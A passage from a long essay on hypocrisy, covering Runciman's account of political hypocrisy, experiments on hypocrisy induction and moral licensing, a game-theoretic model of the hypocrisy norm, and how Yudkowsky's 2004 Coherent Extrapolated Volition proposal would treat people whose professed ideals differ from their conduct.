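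O'Brien and Whelan go further than either of them, arguing that even if hypocrisy in politics is bad, calling it out is worse. Their argument is awkward for Runciman because a candidate who accuses her opponent of believing his own publicity is still attacking his character instead of his policies, and implying that she is free of the fault herself.

### A hidden vice and a promise of authenticity

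Eliot Spitzer prosecuted prostitution rings as attorney general of New York, and as governor he signed a law that raised the penalties for buying sex. In March 2008 he resigned because he had been buying it himself. In *What to Tell the Axe-Man*, Waldron asks why New Yorkers didn't count the prosecutions in his favor, as the tribute vice pays to virtue. Spitzer might have understood the temptation better than a more virtuous prosecutor, as an alcoholic may see the value of a treatment program more clearly than his sober neighbors. One answer is that he had prosecuted other people for what he allowed himself.

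In Runciman's scheme, Spitzer's secret was first-order hypocrisy. He can hardly have deceived himself about paying for sex, and the secret did not stop voters from judging his record on prostitution or Wall Street fraud. But he had also run for governor promising to clean up the state capital and change everything on his first day. If he meant that other politicians had something to hide and he didn't, that was second-order hypocrisy, because it encouraged voters to think that bad characters caused the state's problems and a good man could solve them.

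Suppose Spitzer had faced an opponent, Dale, who was faithful to his wife and promised to be the same man in private as in public and to make no deals. Once elected, Dale needs the votes of legislators who want roads and hospitals for their districts. He can bargain with them in secret and deny it, or he can keep his promise and fail to pass a budget. Dale will never have a sex scandal like Spitzer's, but Runciman would fear him more, because his voters chose him to govern without deals and no government works that way.

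The comparison is fair only if the private vice doesn't affect how the politician governs. A blackmailer who knew about Spitzer's visits could have influenced his decisions as governor, and voters would then have badly misjudged what was at stake.

### The reviewers' objections

David Willetts, a Conservative member of Parliament, reviewed the book for Prospect in *To thine own self be true* (2008). He complained that it had no strong conclusion beyond the distinction between the two orders of hypocrisy. The book does have a further conclusion, though a modest one. Riley reports that Runciman doesn't finally side with the Hillary Clintons against the Bills, and wants a political system with room for both. This makes sense if the greatest danger comes from people who would drive either sort out of politics, but then merely believing one's own act can't be the worst kind of hypocrisy.

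Willetts also reversed the ranking. On his account, knowing hypocrites are the worst because they distort what they do to suit a story. He thought Gordon Brown, then the Labour prime minister, was choosing policies to tell a story that divided him from the Conservatives. Better politicians, he said, tackle real problems and let the story emerge. Willetts was one of Brown's opponents and so not neutral, but the mechanism he described is plausible.

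His other example is the British debate on abortion in 2008. Some of the members who argued for cutting the time limit from twenty-four weeks to twenty thought all abortion was murder, and some of their opponents wanted abortion on demand. Both sides chose arguments that might persuade people who didn't share their deepest beliefs, as the philosopher John Rawls had recommended. They knew what they were doing, so this was first-order hypocrisy at most. Yet Willetts thought it hid the real moral disagreement, which is what Runciman warns against on his last page.

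In Times Higher Education, Tim Dunne wrote that some readers would want a more systematic account of when exceptions to the whole truth are acceptable. Runciman deliberately avoided a single definition of hypocrisy and worked through historical cases, but his last page contains the beginnings of a test. The test is whether voters who believed the pretense would misunderstand what they were choosing. A minister who feigns affection for a colleague passes, but one who invents a reason for a war fails, even if he knows he invented it. This test works better than the distinction between the two orders of hypocrisy, which is at most a clue to who is likely to fail it. The general framework that Robin Douglass later drew from Mandeville is closer to what Dunne's readers would want.

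The two orders are also hard to tell apart from outside. Even the book's reviewers disagree about what second-order hypocrisy is. Willetts describes a man who doesn't admit his hypocrisy to himself, while The Nation's reviewer describes one who knowingly poses as the only respectable man in a crooked world, and both men can give the same speech. The Nation's reviewer adds that people can usually identify harmful lies, and how much damage they did, only in hindsight.

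Runciman's best reply is that insisting on one's own sincerity is a public act. In an earlier book (2006), he had criticized Tony Blair, Brown's predecessor, for what Club Troppo (2006) describes as an overarching insistence on his own good intentions. After the weapons that Blair had cited as grounds for invading Iraq were not found, he told his party's conference in 2004, "I only know what I believe." Listeners could notice that he had answered a question about evidence with a statement about himself, even though they couldn't know whether he was sincere. This reply doesn't help with a leader who deceives himself but doesn't publicly insist on his sincerity.

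### Sincere liars

Runciman had already begun to think that voters punish the wrong hypocrites. In *Liars, Hypocrites and Crybabies*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, he described a Labour conference at which Brown, still waiting to succeed Blair, said it had been a privilege to serve under him. This was true in a narrow sense, but nobody could imagine Brown saying it to his friends. Blair called Brown a remarkable man in a speech meant to cast doubt on him as a successor. Runciman thought Blair came off better because he seemed to be holding nothing back.

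Runciman's most striking evidence comes from Australia. In July 2006 the treasurer, Peter Costello, said that Prime Minister John Howard had broken a 1994 promise to step down in his favor. Howard denied it. In one poll almost half of the voters thought Howard was lying and 36 percent believed him, yet they preferred him to Costello as prime minister by 63 percent to 25. By these figures, at least one voter in ten thought Howard was lying and still preferred him. Costello had kept quiet about the deal for years, and Runciman thinks people resented the bitterness behind his mask of loyalty. They may also have liked Howard's record after a decade of growth. Their tolerance had limits, though, and in 2007 Howard lost the next election and his own seat.

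In his 2018 afterword, Runciman applies the same contrast to the 2016 American election. Hillary Clinton was the honest hypocrite, who edged around the truth, and Donald Trump was the sincere liar, who lied constantly and didn't hide his indifference to the truth. Runciman thinks many people find lying less offensive than hypocrisy because a hypocrite seems to regard herself as a grown-up and the voters as children. The preference for liars was not universal, since Clinton received nearly three million more votes than Trump. Peixoto (2021), in *A Trumpian Mechanism*, puts more weight on how Trump caught his critics off guard.

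Trump's openness also took some skill. Cato Unbound's *Spare Us from Authenticity* (2016) observes that a politician needs a great deal of artifice to keep seeming authentic, and Trump had spent more than a decade playing a version of himself on television.

### Shamelessness

When Clinton suggested in a debate that Trump had paid no federal income tax, he answered that this made him smart. A first-order hypocrite would have denied it or talked about his gifts to charity. By seeming to admit a vice, a candidate can win a reputation for honesty that his other statements don't justify, and he leaves his critics with nothing to expose.

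Some of Trump's supporters wanted the vice itself. Gitlin, in *For the Love of Sin*, quotes the Dallas preacher Robert Jeffress, who said in 2016 that he wanted the meanest, toughest man he could find to deal with Iran and ISIS. Others may have felt relief. Kennedy, in *Is Shamelessness The Answer*, quotes a reviewer who thinks that by refusing to be ashamed, Trump absolves his followers too. An essay excerpted by the Hannah Arendt Center (2016) argues that people voted for Trump because they didn't believe him and trusted American institutions to protect them from the worst he might do. These voters would respond differently to the same exposure. Proof that Trump was ruthless would please Jeffress but might alarm someone who had taken his threats for bluster.

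Farrell, in *Trump's No Hypocrite*, argues that Trump isn't a hypocrite because hypocrisy requires some self-awareness and a clear understanding of the public norms one is evading. Runciman replies, in effect, that the lack of self-awareness is the problem. He grants that Trump is the opportunist he appears to be, but says that Trump pretended democracy consists of bombast and bullying, and promised things he had no idea how to do by democratic means. Runciman calls this hypocrisy about democracy and thinks it can be fatal, whereas he considers hypocrisy in democracy inevitable and often useful.

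Runciman's argument stretches the word "hypocrisy". A man who promises what he can't deliver may only be ignorant, and Trump has governed more effectively than the afterword suggested. Congress passed a large tax cut for him in 2017 and a still larger tax and spending law in 2025. A better example came after Runciman wrote, when Trump lost the 2020 election. He told his supporters that he had won and that they were defending democracy, rather than telling them to ignore the voters. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of them broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. They could misunderstand what was at stake so badly only because they still accepted that the winner of an election should govern.

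Turner (2019), in *Two cheers for hypocrisy when politicians believe in their own lies*, finds the same disagreement between two earlier philosophers. Leszek Kołakowski most feared politicians who profess no principles and simply announce what they will do, because a hypocrite at least puts good principles on the public agenda. Hannah Arendt most feared those who believe their own lies. Runciman is closer to Arendt, and his scheme gives little basis for criticizing a leader who makes no pretence about himself or democracy.

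David Runciman's page at the London Review of Books lists a February 2025 essay called "Feeding Time at the Trough: President $Trump". $Trump is also the name of a digital coin that Trump launched three days before his second inauguration. Companies linked to his business held most of the supply, and in May 2025 he gave a dinner for the 220 largest buyers. The organizers advertised the dinner, whereas a president who sold access in secret would have feared discovery. Even so, his press secretary said that he was attending in his own time and called it ridiculous to suggest that he was acting for his own benefit. The White House evidently still expected some people to object if a president made money from his office.

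A shameless leader also doesn't make the people around him more candid. Gee's *Hypocrite Lecteur*, an essay from Trump's second term, describes technology executives who had banned Trump from their platforms and given money to liberal causes, then courted him when he returned to power. JD Vance, who once called Trump "America's Hitler" and later became his vice president, says he changed his mind.

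## Experiments and signaling models of hypocrisy, 1991–2026

Countries and companies that profess a standard differ from those that don't in so many ways that it is hard to tell what effect professing it has. Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing at random who professes what, although they have to study smaller failings than slavery or torture. In a 1972 study cited in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992), Leonard Bickman interviewed 500 people about the responsibility for removing litter. Ninety-four percent favored removing it, but only 2 percent picked up the litter he had left outside for them to find.

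### Reminding people of their lapses

In 1991 Elliot Aronson, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone tried to persuade college students to use condoms by making them feel like hypocrites. Every student wrote a speech in favor of always using condoms. Half of the students only rehearsed their speeches, while the others delivered them to a video camera, believing that high school students would watch the tape. The researchers also had half of each group recall times when they had not used condoms. The students who made a tape and recalled their lapses expressed the strongest intentions to use condoms more often.

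Psychologists call this procedure hypocrisy induction. Aronson attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict. A student who thinks of himself as honest has just told teenagers to do something he doesn't do, and he can remove the conflict by starting to do it himself.

Because people can state good intentions without acting on them, Stone, Aronson and three colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 students and offered them condoms at a large discount afterward. In results published in 1994, 83 percent of the hypocrisy group bought some, compared with between a third and a half of each of the other groups. Several months later, many of the hypocrisy group told the researchers that they used condoms regularly, but these reports could not be verified.

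Dickerson and her colleagues chose to study showering because they could observe it. During a drought, an experimenter at the University of California, Santa Cruz, stopped 80 women on their way from the swimming pool to the locker room and asked whether they favored saving water. All of them did. One group then answered questions that made them admit they sometimes wasted water in the shower. Another signed a flyer urging other people to take shorter showers, which ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group each swimmer belonged to, timed her shower from a nearby one with a waterproof stopwatch.

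| Group (20 women each) | Average shower | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 302 seconds | 7 |
| Questions only | 248 seconds | 14 |
| Flyer only | 241 seconds | 14 |
| Questions and flyer | 221 seconds | 14 |

The women who answered the questions and signed the flyer showered for 81 seconds less than the women who did neither, the only statistically significant difference in shower times. But only the combination was meant to make the women feel like hypocrites, and it seems to have had no extra effect. The questions alone saved about 54 seconds and the flyer alone about 61. If the two effects had added up, the women who did both would have saved about 114 seconds rather than 81. Dickerson and her colleagues suggest that the women who did only one may have felt slightly hypocritical too, since all the women had just said they favored saving water. With only twenty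 women in each group, and some showers several minutes longer than others, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra effect.

The study also measured only one shower per woman, a few minutes after the conversation. Dickerson and her colleagues cite better evidence of lasting change from Michael Pallak's studies of energy use, in which people who made a public commitment to save energy used less for six months or more. But those people had only made a promise, and nobody had confronted them with their past waste.

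In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies of hypocrisy induction. They found that the procedure improved intentions and behavior, but too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was the reason. They also found signs that recalling one's lapses may be enough, without first advocating the behavior to others.

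A recent French experiment shows that the hypocrisy effect can be much larger on intentions than on conduct. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022), in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, studied 80 white students. They told one group that most students at their university disapproved of discrimination against French people of foreign origin, told another that most students didn't practice it, and told a third both. All three groups then described occasions when they had, for example, avoided or stared at a foreigner. A control group did none of this. When asked how long they would hand out flyers for an antidiscrimination association, the control group offered an average of 10.5 minutes, the two groups that heard one message offered 25.5 and 30, and the group that heard both offered 45.

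The students then played a computer game in which they threw a ball to three computer-controlled players, one of them black. A student who treated everyone equally would have thrown the black player a third of the balls. The control group threw him 29.8 percent and the group that had heard both messages 32.4 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance. The second group did include him slightly sooner. As Mauduy and colleagues acknowledge, only a minority of hypocrisy-induction studies measure behavior.

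Such studies also detect improvement better than they detect excuses, such as Bergman's John deciding that his factory-farmed eggs were fine after all. *Consistent or inconsistent?* (2022) points out that no earlier study had used the procedure to see which rationalizations people adopt. If half the swimmers had taken shorter showers and the other half had decided the drought was exaggerated, the average shower would still have been shorter, but support for saving water would have fallen.

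Even if we accept the results, they give little support to hypocrisy as its defenders describe it. Anna conceals her meat-eating from her colleagues and perhaps avoids thinking about it. The swimmers and students had to think about their own lapses and admit them to a stranger. If they improved, it was because the experimenter interrupted the kind of pretense that Anna keeps up. The experimenter did this politely and in private, and gave them a chance to do better a few minutes later. So the results don't show that exposing Anna in front of her colleagues would have the same effect.

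Testing Swift's claim that pretense becomes real takes a different experiment, in which people argue for something they don't believe. Psychologists have run many of these since the 1950s, usually by asking students to write essays against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse will shift toward the opinion in the essay, while those who had no choice can blame the experimenter and keep their views. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, but whether they had felt free to refuse made no difference.

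This result gives some support to Pascal's idea that people come to hold the views they fake, but it is a problem for the usual explanation of that idea. Perhaps the essay writers thought of arguments they hadn't considered before, which is the explanation Elster would prefer. But they reported their opinions soon after writing just one essay. A courtier who goes to church for ten years without believing has far more practice at pretending, and also far more time to get used to not meaning it.

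### Moral licensing

Other experiments suggest that expressing a virtue can make people behave worse. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller let students reject some crudely sexist statements, then asked them whether a job in a male-dominated trade would suit a man better than a woman. Men who had just had the chance to show that they weren't sexist were more willing to say that it would. Psychologists call this moral licensing, meaning that people feel freer to do something less good after doing or saying something good.

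This would count against the developmental claim, since Anna's speech at lunch might make her feel better about her dinner. But it isn't clear how common the effect is. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a 2015 analysis that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists consider fairly small. She warns that selective publication distorts such averages, because journals prefer experiments that find an effect. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) analyzed experiments in which people had two successive chances to act morally, and estimated the licensing effect at only 0.11.

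Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which somebody could see what the participants did with those in which nobody could. After correcting for selective publication, they estimated an effect of 0.51 standard deviations for observed participants, which means that the average person who had first done something good then behaved worse than about 70 percent of the people who hadn't. For unobserved participants, the estimate was −0.01, which is practically zero.

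Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. Once other people think well of you, you can risk a small lapse in front of them because they will probably judge it kindly. When you are alone, your reputation gives you no such protection. This would also explain why many attempts to repeat the original experiments online had failed, since online participants are usually alone. However, nobody randomly assigned the 115 studies to have an audience or not, so those with an audience may have differed in other ways.

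The finding complicates Mandeville's view that the prospect of praise keeps people in order. It may do so only until they have received enough praise. But the lapses in these experiments are mild, such as keeping a little more money or preferring a white candidate to an equally qualified black one. The experiments don't show that giving sermons makes a preacher more likely to have a secret affair. An affair would ruin his reputation if people found out, so he would have to hide it, and Rotella and colleagues found no licensing when nobody was watching.

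Donnelly lists several conditions that may determine whether a good deed leads to another good deed or to a worse one, though she says psychologists don't understand this well. One is whether the deed cost anything. In an experiment that Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues reported in 2012, people who had been generous at their own expense went on behaving well, while those whose generosity had cost them nothing did not. By this standard, professing an ideal is risky because it requires no sacrifice. How people think about a good deed may matter too. Those who see it as progress toward a goal tend to relax, while those who see it as a sign of their commitments tend to continue. Myrdal's Americans thought in terms of progress, trusting that their country was steadily approaching its ideals.

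Hypocrisy induction and moral licensing experiments both begin with people affirming a standard. In hypocrisy induction, the experimenter then makes participants think about their failures to meet it, and their behavior tends to improve. In licensing experiments, nobody mentions their failures, and participants either relax or carry on as before. If this comparison is fair, an unmet ideal improves conduct mainly when somebody reminds people that they aren't meeting it. Hardly anyone did this when companies missed their emissions targets.

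### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand suspected that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a vice leads others to believe that the condemner doesn't have it. They investigated this idea in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017).

The first study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* had 619 participants. They read about a runner who took drugs, a student who cheated on a chemistry exam, an employee who missed a team deadline and a hiker who was unfaithful. In some versions the character they judged condemned the behavior in conversation, and in others somebody else did. Participants thought better of characters who condemned it, but only when they weren't told how those characters behaved. So people treat condemnation as evidence of good conduct, but disregard it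 when they know how the person behaves.

In a second study, condemning a practice improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do it", perhaps because a direct claim to virtue sounds like boasting. Condemnation's larger effect on reputation also helps explain why participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if he had condemned the practice than if he had simply denied doing it. They judged the hypocrite more harshly than the liar, although the hypocrite may have said nothing false.

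The last two studies separated deception from inconsistency. Jordan and her colleagues invented "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. But participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to a different, equally serious offense. Those confessions showed that the hypocrites were imperfect but still left a false impression of their behavior on the issue they had preached about.

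Participants were reacting to short invented stories, and people may be less generous to a real colleague who lectures them about meat while admitting that he eats it. But the hypocrites in these stories, like the employer who denounces racism and discriminates in hiring, got no credit for endorsing the right standard.

The results support Lukas Gloor's advice to admit that one falls short. In *The Hypocrisy Trap*, Hallsworth recommends this to campaigners, since someone can always find a gap between what they say and what they do. He notes that an honest hypocrite gets less credit at first but loses less if somebody exposes him. Some people will therefore prefer to pretend, especially if they need the credit immediately and don't expect to get caught.

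### A model of the hypocrisy norm

Jeffers and Schaefer draw on Jordan's findings to argue that the hypocrisy norm, the practice of condemning people whose conduct doesn't match their words, lets people trust one another. Their model is a game between a vegan organization and a job applicant.

The applicant is drawn at random and is either a committed vegan or a meat-lover. Only she knows which. She tells the interviewer either that she believes in veganism or that she sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and he then decides whether to hire her. Both types of applicant get a payoff of 1 if hired and 0 if not. The interviewer gets 1 if he hires a vegan, 0 if he hires a meat-lover, and *a* if he leaves the job empty, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the share of vegans among the applicants.

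If applicants can lie without penalty, they all say they are vegans and the interviewer learns nothing. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. He gets p on average if he hires and a if he doesn't, so he hires only if p is greater than a. Suppose that 30 percent of applicants are vegans and that leaving the job empty is worth 0.4 to him. Hiring would bring him 0.3 on average, so he turns everyone away, including the vegans he would have hired if he could identify them.

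Now suppose that other people punish hypocrites, at a cost of c to anyone whose words don't match her conduct. A meat-lover who poses as a vegan and gets the job ends up with 1 − c. If c is greater than 1, this is worse than the 0 she gets by telling the truth, so she tells the truth. The two types separate, and the interviewer can hire everyone who says she is a vegan and nobody else. On average he gets

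0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The vegans gain even more, because all of them now get jobs that none of them could get before. The meat-lovers lose nothing in this example, since the interviewer wasn't hiring them anyway, but they would lose if vegans were more common. With 60 percent vegans and no norm, the interviewer would hire everybody and get 0.6. The norm would raise his payoff to 0.76, and the meat-lovers would lose their jobs.

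If c is less than 1, posing as a vegan is still worthwhile for anyone who gets the job by it. Jeffers and Schaefer show that any cooperation then rests on pooled signals, so the interviewer has to hire without knowing who is really a vegan. In the first example, if c were 0.9, the interviewer's payoff would be 0.4, the same as if nobody minded hypocrisy.

The cost c depends on both the chance of getting caught and the punishment. If people catch one hypocrite in five, the punishment has to be more than five times as bad as the job is good. This may be one reason people react so strongly to hypocrites. But Jeffers and Schaefer also point out that some people mind blame much more than others, so a given punishment will deter only some of the meat-lovers.

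Partial deterrence can be enough to make the claims credible. Suppose the threat of blame deters 35 of the 70 meat-lovers in every hundred applicants. The other 35 still claim to be vegans, along with the 30 who are. About 46 percent of the claims are then true, which is above the 40 percent threshold, so the interviewer hires everyone who makes one. He gets 0.3 from the vegans and 0.14 from the jobs he leaves empty, for a total of 0.44, slightly more than he would get without the norm. The 35 remaining hypocrites also get jobs because of the norm, since the interviewer would believe nobody if it hadn't deterred the others.

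### What hypocrites depend on

The example refines Elster's point that pretending to care helps only if some people really do. A false claim to be vegan is useful only while interviewers believe such claims, and they keep believing them only while enough are true. The meat-lover who lies about being vegan has no respect for veganism, yet she behaves exactly as the tribute claim would predict.

On this model, punishing hypocrites may protect the standard they honor by pretending to meet it. If nobody punished them, more meat-lovers would pose as vegans until the claim became worthless, and then even hypocrites would have no reason to make it. A pretense in the model is useful to the pretender only because exposure keeps the number of pretenders down, whereas Shklar and the other critics of antihypocrisy tend to treat exposure as a threat to useful pretenses.

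Shklar still has a good reply, because too much punishment can also destroy the signal. Jeffers and Schaefer mention that blaming people is costly, and that honest people sometimes change their minds, make mistakes or face false accusations. Suppose the public catches one in five meat-lovers who pose as vegans, but also condemns one in ten real vegans, perhaps over a single lapse. A punishment of less than five times the value of the job doesn't deter the meat-lovers. A punishment of more than ten times its value makes it too risky for real vegans to say what they believe, because they can expect to lose more than the job is worth. Only a punishment between the two separates the vegans from the hypocrites. If the public became as likely to condemn one group as the other, no punishment would separate them. Hallsworth has a similar worry, that people may stay silent about issues that matter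 for fear that others will call them hypocrites.

Political accusations are a hard case for the theory. If people condemn hypocrisy to find out whom they can trust, we would expect them to scrutinize their own side most closely. But when Al Gore campaigned against climate change while living in a house that used a great deal of energy, most of the criticism came from people on the right, who didn't object to large houses. Jeffers and Schaefer grant that politicians' opponents often act in bad faith, but reply that a norm can deter people whatever the motives of those who enforce it. They also suggest praising people who expose hypocrites on their own side, which would help, although few people will want to do it.

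The model also assumes that posing tells us something about what kind of person an applicant is. A little evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), in which people who were more hypocritical in blaming others were also less willing to make an effort for someone else. The experiment didn't establish whether they were pretending or sincerely believed in the standards they applied to others, so its results don't distinguish swindlers from people with weak self-control.

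Both are the same type in the model. Chance makes each applicant a vegan or a meat-lover before the game begins, and her type never changes, so the model can't show whether pretense reforms anyone. Swift would have predicted that posing as a vegan for five years would gradually turn meat-lovers into vegans. If he were right, a norm that made them tell the truth at the interview would prevent some conversions, and the 0.58 would leave out that loss.

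It would also leave out any harm from bad example. When the types separate, seventy of every hundred people openly say they see nothing wrong with eating meat, whereas before they all pretended to disapprove. The interviewer is better off, but Leszczynski would have pointed out that everyone else now hears the case for meat from people who used to keep quiet. Jordan's participants didn't have to consider this either, because they judged one character at a time.

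Jeffers and Schaefer mention in passing that a would-be hypocrite could instead comply with a standard she secretly loathes. Adding this option to the game makes the norm more useful than it looks. Suppose that giving up meat would reduce an applicant's payoff by 0.6, and that the organization only cares what its employees eat. If nobody punishes hypocrisy, she claims to be a vegan, keeps eating meat and gets a payoff of 1. Once the expected punishment exceeds 0.6, she does better to give up meat and take the job, for a payoff of 0.4. The threat of exposure then changes her conduct, which pretense alone did not. She still likes meat as much as before, and would go back to it if her colleagues stopped caring.

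## Extrapolating the wish to be a better person: Yudkowsky's proposal of 2004

The interviewer in Jeffers and Schaefer's model has to rely on an applicant's words because he can't see into her mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a machine that could. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a California research group, on what people should have an artificial intelligence (AI) do if it became far more intelligent and powerful than they are. An AI that only obeyed people would carry out their mistakes. One that followed a fixed list of moral principles would ignore whatever its programmers had left out and preserve their errors. It chilled him that Black Americans had been made to ride at the back of the bus so recently, and he thought later generations might be just as horrified by some of our habits.

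Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if it were improved in certain ways, and act where those wishes agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

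Yudkowsky imagines people who know more and think faster. With faster thinking, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see an easier way. People would also have "grown up farther together", because Yudkowsky didn't want to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell. Being "more the people we wished we were" is the improvement most relevant to hypocrisy.

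### Fred's plan to kill Steve

Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts other people. The AI finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that he will stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. It then traces his decision back to his hatred of Steve and finds that his stated reason is a rationalization. Finally, it works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

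Fred is a hypocrite like Polly, the geologist who may have told herself that the evidence, not the salary, changed her mind. He professes a motive he doesn't have, and he may believe his own story. The AI leaves the killing out because that story is false. If Fred really wanted to protect Steve's victims, he would still want to kill Steve after his hatred faded, and the AI would need another reason to leave it out, such as a fact about Steve that Fred didn't know.

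Yudkowsky uses the word "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, as humans, wish we were. He wants the AI to take account of both. When people object that most of humanity is rotten, he replies that they must be comparing it with something better, and that this idea of something better came from a human mind. His reply is close to the tribute claim, since it finds evidence of a standard in people who don't meet it. But Hegel's hypocrite also knows what is good and has no wish to be better. Yudkowsky thought that most people have this wish, but he admitted that he was relying on intuition, which he called worthless as evidence. He took seriously the possibility that only a fifth of humanity cares about being nice.

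### Running two hypocrites through the procedure

Suppose there are two versions of Anna, who condemns factory-farmed meat at work and eats it at home. The first believes what she says but keeps giving in to habit, and the second only wants her colleagues to like her.

Yudkowsky's AI might have a complete readout of each woman's brain, or at least an approximate model of her mind. It finds that the first Anna cares about animals even when nobody is listening, and it predicts that she would be glad to lose her taste for meat. Her ideal therefore counts for more than her habit, just as Fred's principle counted for more than his plan. The AI finds that the second Anna made her speech because she wanted approval, and it predicts that she would be relieved to drop the subject if her colleagues stopped caring about animals. Her volition therefore includes the wish to be liked but not the ideal.

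In both cases the AI uses what people profess as evidence, but it also looks for what caused them to say it and what they would say under other conditions, so it could in principle tell a sincere wish from a pose. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that all hypocrisy is either deception or weakness of will, which would make the sorting fairly neat. But one person can do both. If Anna cares somewhat about animals and somewhat about her reputation, the AI would have to do more than put her in one category.

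Yudkowsky also concedes that the AI may not model individuals closely. A simulation detailed enough to predict Anna perfectly might be a person with interests of its own. He suggests that rough guesses about a whole population could be enough for emergencies. An AI with little information would presumably rely more on what people say and do in public, which is the evidence that hypocrites distort.

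The second Anna's case is more complicated because Yudkowsky's extrapolation has people grow up together, under social forces that make them nicer. He describes it as an approximation to watching someone think and mature for fifty years. Fifty more years among vegans might turn the second Anna into the first if Swift was right that pretense eventually becomes real, but if he was wrong, she would only get better at giving the speech. The AI would therefore have to determine whether Swift was right to know what she wants. It would also have to decide whether she would welcome her colleagues' pressure, since Yudkowsky allows it to leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

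Even a perfect account of Anna's mind might not show which part of it is her real self. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a 2007 post, "Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?" According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Self-deception*, he argued that when the part of a person that speaks wants to become more rational, other people can ally with that part and need not assume hypocrisy, even if weakness of will (akrasia) makes the person act otherwise. In a passage quoted there, he says that treating people's impulses, and not their stated moral reasoning, as their real selves is a controversial step, and that anyone who takes it should describe akrasia as strength of will.

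The economist Robin Hanson was less trusting. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he says that people who notice their own hypocrisy can start living up to their ideals or admit that they care less about them than they thought. He thinks most try the first and mostly add a few more layers of self-deception. A cynic might similarly suspect that a drunk who regrets his drinking says he wants to change because people are kinder to the repentant. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* considers this theory and rejects it as meaningless. Part of the cynic's suspicion does seem meaningful, because a mind reader could find out whether the drunk would feel the same regret without an audience. But finding that he feels both the regret and the craving wouldn't show which he should act on.

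Yudkowsky's two discussions are consistent if the AI sides with a person's considered principles rather than with everything he says. Fred's principle about hatred and his excuse about Steve both came from the part of him that speaks, so someone who sided with that part uncritically might have helped him commit the murder.

### The safeguards and their demotion

Yudkowsky doesn't want people to treat one another as the AI would treat Fred. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, partly because Fred could use an AI that always obeyed him to commit murder.

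Some of these precautions use three measures of how far the AI should trust its own prediction. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now. Fred would agree to take box B as soon as somebody told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance volition, which a person might accept only after a long education. At long distance, Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when a person might develop in several directions. Muddle is self-contradiction. If Anna would resent having to give up meat but would also be ashamed to keep eating it, her wish is muddled. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

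The AI also looks for agreement between people, but not by simple majority vote. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. If a clear preference counted ten times as much as a muddled one, for example, the smaller group would win by 100 to 60. People who profess an ideal without much caring about it would therefore add little to its weight, even if there were many of them.

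Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The rule applies to narrow prohibitions, which leave most of the future open. A ban on alcohol is phrased as a "don't", but it excludes every future in which anybody drinks, so it should need much more agreement than a ban on poisoning wells.

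Yudkowsky also preferred that the AI set a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives. These rules would be more like laws of nature than laws passed by a parliament, and people should be able to learn and understand all of them. His example of a current rule he would like to change is that everyone ages, weakens and dies. An AI that followed this approach might end factory farming, but it would not supervise what Anna eats for dinner.

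Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts, which he kept in the published version. He had confused the AI's starting procedure with the world people would like to end up in. The procedure only has to work out what people would want, including what they would want to replace it with. He therefore reclassified the preference for background rules, and the rules about agreement and about "do" and "don't", as optional features that the AI might add later. He said these were guesses and harder to remove than to add. He also feared that a procedure that always required compromise could never be replaced by a better one.

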